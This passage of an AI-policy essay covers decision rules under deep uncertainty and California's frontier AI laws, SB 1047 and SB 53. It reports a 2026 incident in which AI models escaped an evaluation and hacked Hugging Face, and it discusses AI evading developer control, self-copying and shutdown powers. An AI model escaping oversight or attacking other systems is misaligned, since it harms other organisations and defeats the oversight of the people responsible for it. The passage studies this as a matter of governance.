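The minister could avoid pooling by using minimax regret, a rule associated with the statistician Leonard Savage. She works out each option's largest possible regret and picks the option with the smallest one. The table shows the expected total for each option if a given expert is right, with the regret in brackets.

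| Estimate | Nothing | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 (0) | 2.7 (1.7) | 50.2 (49.2) |
| 0.5% | 5 (0) | 5.5 (0.5) | 51 (46) |
| 2% | 20 (4) | 16 (0) | 54 (38) |
| 10% | 100 (30) | 72 (2) | 70 (0) |
| 40% | 400 (270) | 282 (152) | 130 (0) |
| Largest regret | 270 | 152 | 49 |

The strong measure wins because its largest regret, 49, is the smallest of the three. But if the minister leaves out the expert who said 40%, the largest regrets become 30 for doing nothing, 2 for the moderate measure and 49 for the strong one, so the moderate measure wins. The rule needs no probabilities for the experts' views, but whoever chooses which experts to include can decide the result. The mean has the same weakness here, since without the 40% estimate it falls to 3.15% and also leads to the moderate measure. The median leads to the moderate measure with or without that estimate.

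Lempert and colleagues acknowledge several faults in Savage's rule, all of which matter for AI. The rule doesn't account for how many people hold a view, so a thousand more experts who put the risk at 0.1% would not change the result. It can give too much weight to unlikely disasters. It also rewards people for exaggerating. On the panel without the 40% expert, the rule selects the strong measure if the highest estimate is above about 19.4%. The expert who believes the risk is 10% prefers the strong measure, and she could get it by claiming 20%.

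The medians from the 2023 experiment show that a change of one percentage point in one group's estimate can change which measure wins. With estimates of 0.12% and 20%, the largest regret is 52 for the moderate measure, which costs 2, and 49 for the strong measure, which costs 50, so the strong measure wins. If the concerned group's median had been 19%, the moderate measure's largest regret would have been 47, and it would have won.

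It is more useful to ask how much weight the minister would have to give the most worried expert, whose estimate is 40%, for the weighted average to reach 9.6%. If she weights the other four equally, the answer is about 17.5%. Choosing the moderate measure is therefore a bet that this expert deserves less weight than that. She still has to decide whether to make the bet, but she can ask her advisers whether the expert deserves that much weight and explain her answer to the public.

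### Waiting for a warning

The minister could also try an adaptive plan. She takes the moderate measure now, spends 1 more on preparing the strong one, and pays 50 to adopt it if a warning comes. Suppose a false alarm occurs in 10% of the futures that would have had no catastrophe anyway. If a warning comes in time in 70% of the futures heading for catastrophe, the plan's largest regret over the five estimates is 30, compared with 49 for the strong measure. But if it comes in time in only half of them, the plan's largest regret is 66, and if she follows the minimax rule, she should take the strong measure immediately. The plan needs timely warnings in about 59% of those futures to beat the strong measure.

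Nobody knows the real figure for AI, and fast progress makes late warnings more likely. Suppose a new law takes two years to pass and enforce. At the United Nations panel's doubling time of four to seven months, the length of the tasks AI agents can complete will grow between 11-fold and 64-fold in that time. If agents become dangerous once they can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, the trigger for starting work on the law would have to be between 2.5 and 15 hours. METR's estimate for February 2026 was already 12 hours, so a government that started today would probably be too late.

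Preparation makes a big difference. If the government already has the legal powers and trained inspectors, and can respond in three months, the trigger could be between 95 and 119 hours. This is a strong reason to pass laws with triggers in advance, as California has tried to do. It also means an adaptive plan must include real preparation. Lempert and colleagues warn that decision-makers sometimes pretend to be adaptive to put off hard choices or pass them to someone else. A minister who promises to act on a warning but has no powers, staff or budget ready is doing the same.

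### Few applications to AI so far

Few uses of these methods for AI policy have been published, and most are qualitative. RAND has run exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, describes a series of these exercises about a robot insurgency. Girven, also writing about the RAND project, counts 52 two-hour sessions, each based on one of nine crises. The players included policymakers, researchers and people from industry. The aim is to find out which decisions and plans a government would need in a crisis. Such exercises can reveal, for example, that nobody has the authority to shut down a data centre, but a few dozen discussions can't map the conditions under which a policy fails.

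Other work consists mainly of proposals. Kilian (2024) sets out a research agenda that combines scenarios with simulation. *Rebooting AI Governance*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recommends designing AI policy with methods for deep uncertainty. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that these methods could improve the strained conversation between experts, officials and the public in a rapidly changing world. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 LessWrong post, says its author had seen many probabilistic forecasts about AI but no computational modelling of this kind. There seems to be no AI equivalent of the Colorado study, in which a government body tested real options against thousands of possible futures and published the failures.

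### The missing model of AI's effects

The most serious obstacle is that nobody has a trusted simulation of how AI will affect society. The Colorado planners could rely on the physics of water, a century of measurements and a detailed model of the reservoirs. A model of AI catastrophe would have to include how companies compete, how AI systems behave when they are far more capable than today's, and how governments respond. Its programmers would be guessing at much of this, and running the model more times would not correct their bad guesses.

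Lempert and colleagues reply that the model only has to produce plausible futures varied enough to expose a policy's weaknesses, not predict anything. That answer is reasonable as far as it goes, and even the three-option example can expose a weakness. If the strong measure removes only 40% of the risk instead of 80%, it beats the moderate measure only when p is above 48%, so even the most worried expert on the panel would reject it. A ministry could learn from this to study whether the strong measure works before debating p again. But the model can't show which effectiveness figure is right, and because the programmers chose the futures, a claim that a policy "succeeds in 90% of futures" would mean very little.

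That choice also creates a conflict between two parts of the method. Lempert and colleagues advise analysts to include doubtful futures, because leaving out an important one does more harm than including an impossible one. This is good advice for finding weaknesses, since officials can review a far-fetched failure and ignore it. But under minimax regret, one far-fetched future can determine the decision, as the 40% expert did. A ministry should therefore search for failures as widely as it can, but publish its reasons for letting any future determine the result.

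## California's frontier AI law, passed without an agreed estimate of risk

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed one AI safety bill in September 2024 and signed another exactly a year later. Experts still disagreed about the chance of a catastrophe when he signed the second bill. It probably succeeded because it required much less of AI companies, and most of its requirements made sense at almost any estimate of the risk.

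### The bill Newsom vetoed

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the first bill, SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists its main requirements as safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly. The bill also barred companies from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

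That ban would have been hard to apply without a view of how likely the harm was. Two people who put the chance of harm from a new model at 0.1% and 20% could disagree about whether releasing it was reasonable. The company would have had to make that judgment first, and a court might have had to review it after a disaster.

Scientists were divided on the bill. Bengio and Hinton signed a public letter that called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. LeCun opposed it and argued that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote that the bill was well-intended but would harm American innovation, according to Fortune (2024), which also noted that her AI start-up had raised $230 million. Bengio and Hinton were mainly concerned with the size of the danger and Li with the harm the bill would do, so neither side addressed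 the other's argument. A post on the blog thezvi described the burden as modest, since the bill mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he did not say that the risk was small. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" if smaller, specialised models turned out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

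Newsom could have written the same message whether he put the risk at 1% or 20%. His first objection even supported regulating more models. The demand for empirical analysis was harder to meet because it raised the evidence dilemma again.

### A working group that left the probability open

Newsom then asked Li and two other academic leaders, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, to advise him. Their group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the following June. Li had opposed SB 1047, but Bengio and Narayanan were both among the reviewers of the draft report.

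The group addressed the dispute over probability in one sentence, "Experts disagree on the probability of these risks", then said that California would need rules nonetheless. It did not pool estimates or give a range. Following the International AI Safety Report, Bommasani and colleagues separated harms with clear evidence, such as scams and biased decisions, from those with incomplete but growing evidence, such as AI-assisted biological attacks and loss of control. Some experts thought the second kind was decades away, while others thought it could harm whole societies within months. The group concluded that the state should adopt policies that produce more evidence.

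It also argued that evidence can include more than past harm. Bommasani and colleagues point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. The comparison has limited value, because nobody has a tested theory of loss of control over AI like the one physicists have for nuclear explosions.

Most of the group's case rests on three precedents:

- **The internet.** Its designers built it for a small community of people who trusted each other. In 1988 a student released a program meant to count the machines on the network, and it compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Many of the weaknesses outlasted the incident because they were part of the design.
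- **Tobacco.** Cigarette companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they told the public that the science was uncertain. The first federal rule, in 1966, required one mild line of warning on each packet. A settlement in 1998 cost the companies an estimated $200–240 billion over its first 25 years.
- **Energy.** ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company publicly described such projections as speculative.

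These cases support the group's view that secrecy makes a real danger worse. But all three dangers turned out to be real, and the group chose them with hindsight. Its examples of successful regulation (pesticides, building codes and seat belts) have the same limitation. A fairer test would have included feared technologies that proved harmless, since an official in 2025 could not know whether AI would prove dangerous or harmless.

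The argument for transparency is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the precedents. In a 2024 index of AI developers' transparency, the average score was 31% for how they reduced risks and 15% for their models' effects on society. Companies already produce much of this information, so publishing it should cost little. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted outside evaluators, because developers don't fully understand their own models. They wanted protection for whistleblowers too, because a company can break its own safety policy without breaking any law.

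Incident reporting appealed to the group partly because it burdens a company only when something goes wrong. Bommasani and colleagues advised the state to begin with a tightly defined set of harms, so that important reports would not get lost among trivial ones, and to review the definition often.

### What SB 53 requires

Senator Scott Wiener rewrote a second bill, SB 53, to follow this advice. According to his announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the July 2025 amendments built on the group's principle of "trust, but verify". Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

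The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) groups the main duties into publishing a safety framework, publishing a report before releasing a new model, sending risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and reporting critical safety incidents to that office. Companies normally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fines go up to $1 million per violation.

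Newsom complained that SB 1047 left out smaller models, but this law leaves them out too. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that such models may one day pose "significant catastrophic risk" and that the state may then need further legislation. Since Newsom signed it anyway, the size limit was probably not his decisive reason for vetoing SB 1047.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

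- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to a crime such as murder or theft, by an AI acting without meaningful human oversight
- an AI evading the control of its developer or user

This is a far smaller catastrophe than the ones in most surveys of AI risk, and the LEAP panel's experts and superforecasters gave similar estimates for harm on roughly this scale. By setting such a low threshold, the legislature avoided most of the dispute about extinction, because a legislator who thought extinction from AI absurd could still want to know about models that might help someone kill more than 50 people.

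### Which duties depend on the probability

| Duty | Does it depend on how likely a catastrophe is? | Evidence it could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | No, a catastrophe only has to be possible | What each company tests for and which results would make it act |
| Publish a report before releasing a model | No | Findings that outsiders can compare between companies |
| Send the state summaries of the risks from internal use | No, but the company judges the risk itself | Early signs of danger in models the public can't use |
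| Report critical safety incidents | No, it applies once something has happened | Records of real failures |
| Protect whistleblowers | Partly, because a worker who reports a danger must have reason to think it substantial | Facts a company would prefer to hide |

The first four duties resemble the cheap accident-reporting scheme in the earlier invented example, where the threshold for acting was well below even the sceptics' estimate. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, the rule that depended most on the probability of harm.

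Safety frameworks will probably do little to narrow the disagreement, because they describe what companies intend to do. Incident reports and assessments of internal use are more promising, because they bear on the best crux from the 2023 experiment, whether AI develops dangerous abilities such as copying itself. A company might see the first signs of such abilities in a model it hasn't released, and its assessments of internal use could alert the state to them.

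How much officials can learn from a year without reports depends on how many escapes companies must report. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is on a dangerous path. She puts the chance of a serious escape in a given year at 80% if it is and 20% if it isn't. If companies must report every escape, a year without reports should lower her estimate from 20% to about 6%. If the rules cover only one escape in ten, it should lower her estimate only to 19%.

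Late amendments to SB 53 made this problem worse. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". Under the final text, a loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, so a near miss usually does not. Aviation authorities, by contrast, collect confidential reports of safety problems before anyone gets hurt, a system Bommasani and colleagues had cited.

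Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 also narrowed which whistleblowers are eligible for protection. The law protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger by chance may have to rely on older, more general laws.

### The incident the law did not cover

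SB 53 faced its first serious test in July 2026, seven months after it took effect, when two OpenAI models escaped from an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face. Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of these incidents triggered the law and that OpenAI itself revealed the hack. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold and that Wiener called the choice of a narrower law a mistake.

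This was the kind of evidence the working group had hoped to collect. AI systems had left a test environment and attacked another company, but SB 53 did not require anyone to tell the state. The public found out because a company chose to disclose it.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor those models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition closely fits the Hugging Face hack, but it could miss other kinds of failure, such as a model copying itself to rented computers without breaking into anything.

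The state also used the courts. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and later issued a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued OpenAI, blaming a lack of safeguards for the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). He didn't need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe to sue, because the hack had already happened. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that courts fill the gaps legislatures leave, as they did after the 1988 internet incident, when prosecutors convicted a student but the weaknesses remained.

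Outsiders can't yet tell how many reports the Office of Emergency Services has received under SB 53, or whether they changed any official's mind, because the office does not have to publish its first anonymised summary of incidents until 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes the law as a way out of the evidence dilemma and a "critical first step". It also finds that California still has to strengthen independent testing, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Cuéllar and several other members of the working group helped write this friendly assessment, so its list of gaps is more convincing than its praise.

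### Stricter versions in New York and Illinois

Two other states have passed similar laws. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), large developers there will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, a fifth of California's usual limit. Meeting the shorter deadline should not cost much more, and faster reporting could matter a great deal if an escaped model is still active.

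Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster (July 2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. In California, such checks are still voluntary. The state passed two auditing laws in 2026. SB 813 lets the state approve independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register. Moses points out that neither law requires developers to hire a verifier or auditor.

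Audits cost more than reports, so whether they are worthwhile depends more on the size of the risk. If audits cost ten times as much as the reporting scheme in the earlier invented example and removed the same share of the risk, the threshold would rise from 0.01% to 0.1%, just below the sceptics' 0.12%. But audits may well remove a larger share, because companies have an obvious reason to play down bad news in their own risk reports, and outsiders can check whether they did. Audits will be less useful if they check only that a company follows its own framework, because they won't reveal whether the framework is too weak.

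### Too weak for one side, too heavy for the other

People who accept the high estimates have good reason to think SB 53 does too little. It sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release. Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) criticises the legislature for giving up provisions on safety and liability after industry lobbying. The maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large, and it is negligible for the biggest companies. Even if the law removed a tenth of the danger, the concerned group's estimate of 20% would fall only to 18%.

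Supporters of SB 53 can reply that its main purpose is to inform later decisions. That is a reasonable defence, but information about a danger doesn't reduce it until somebody acts. California did act in the autumn of 2026, but the hack that prompted it had come to light through a voluntary disclosure, so SB 53 contributed little to that response.

People who accept the low estimates object that companies are paying to document harms that may never happen. The cost also grows as states add their own deadlines and forms, which is why Bommasani and colleagues had urged states to align their rules. The objection is fairly weak for SB 53 alone, because the full set of duties applies only to companies with large revenues and much of the paperwork describes work they already do. The events of July also made part of the danger less speculative, since an AI system has now escaped and attacked another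 company, although the damage came nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion.

Sceptics have a better argument, which is that such laws can lead a state to expensive controls without it ever having defended an estimate of the risk, because it can justify each small step as a cheap precaution. California may soon show whether this happens.

### Powers that would need an estimate

In September 2026 Newsom ordered officials to study stronger rules, including a "kill switch" for frontier models and a wider definition of reportable incidents. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). He gave specific incidents as his reasons, and again no probability. The preamble to *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) cites apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons, and AI agents that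 had hacked companies, in some cases undetected for months.

The resulting advice appeared on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum standards for all AI companies, require independent testing at every stage of a model's development, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

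Some of these powers depend more than others on the disputed probability. A shutdown power imposes fairly little burden until officials use it, and by then they would be facing a particular emergency. They would still have to weigh the danger against the harm to everyone who relies on the model, but they would know far more than they do now. Minimum standards for all AI companies would address Newsom's 2024 complaint about smaller models. They would also impose compliance costs on the small developers that SB 53 mostly spares, so legislators would have to ask how much danger those developers pose.

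A cap on recursive self-improvement is the policy whose justification depends most on the risk estimate. It could delay new medicines and other benefits, and its main justification is a danger that nobody has observed. A legislator who accepts the concerned group's 20% estimate could easily support it, while one who accepts 0.12% would want strong evidence that the cap had few downsides or was very effective. Measures that are worthwhile even if no catastrophe would occur, such as better cybersecurity, don't raise this problem.

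Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, as Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports. But Moses explains that new California laws usually take effect the January after they pass, unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent. On that schedule, a law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, about 17 months after the Hugging Face hack. At the UN panel's doubling time of four to seven months, the tasks that AI agents can complete would grow five- to 19-fold over that period.
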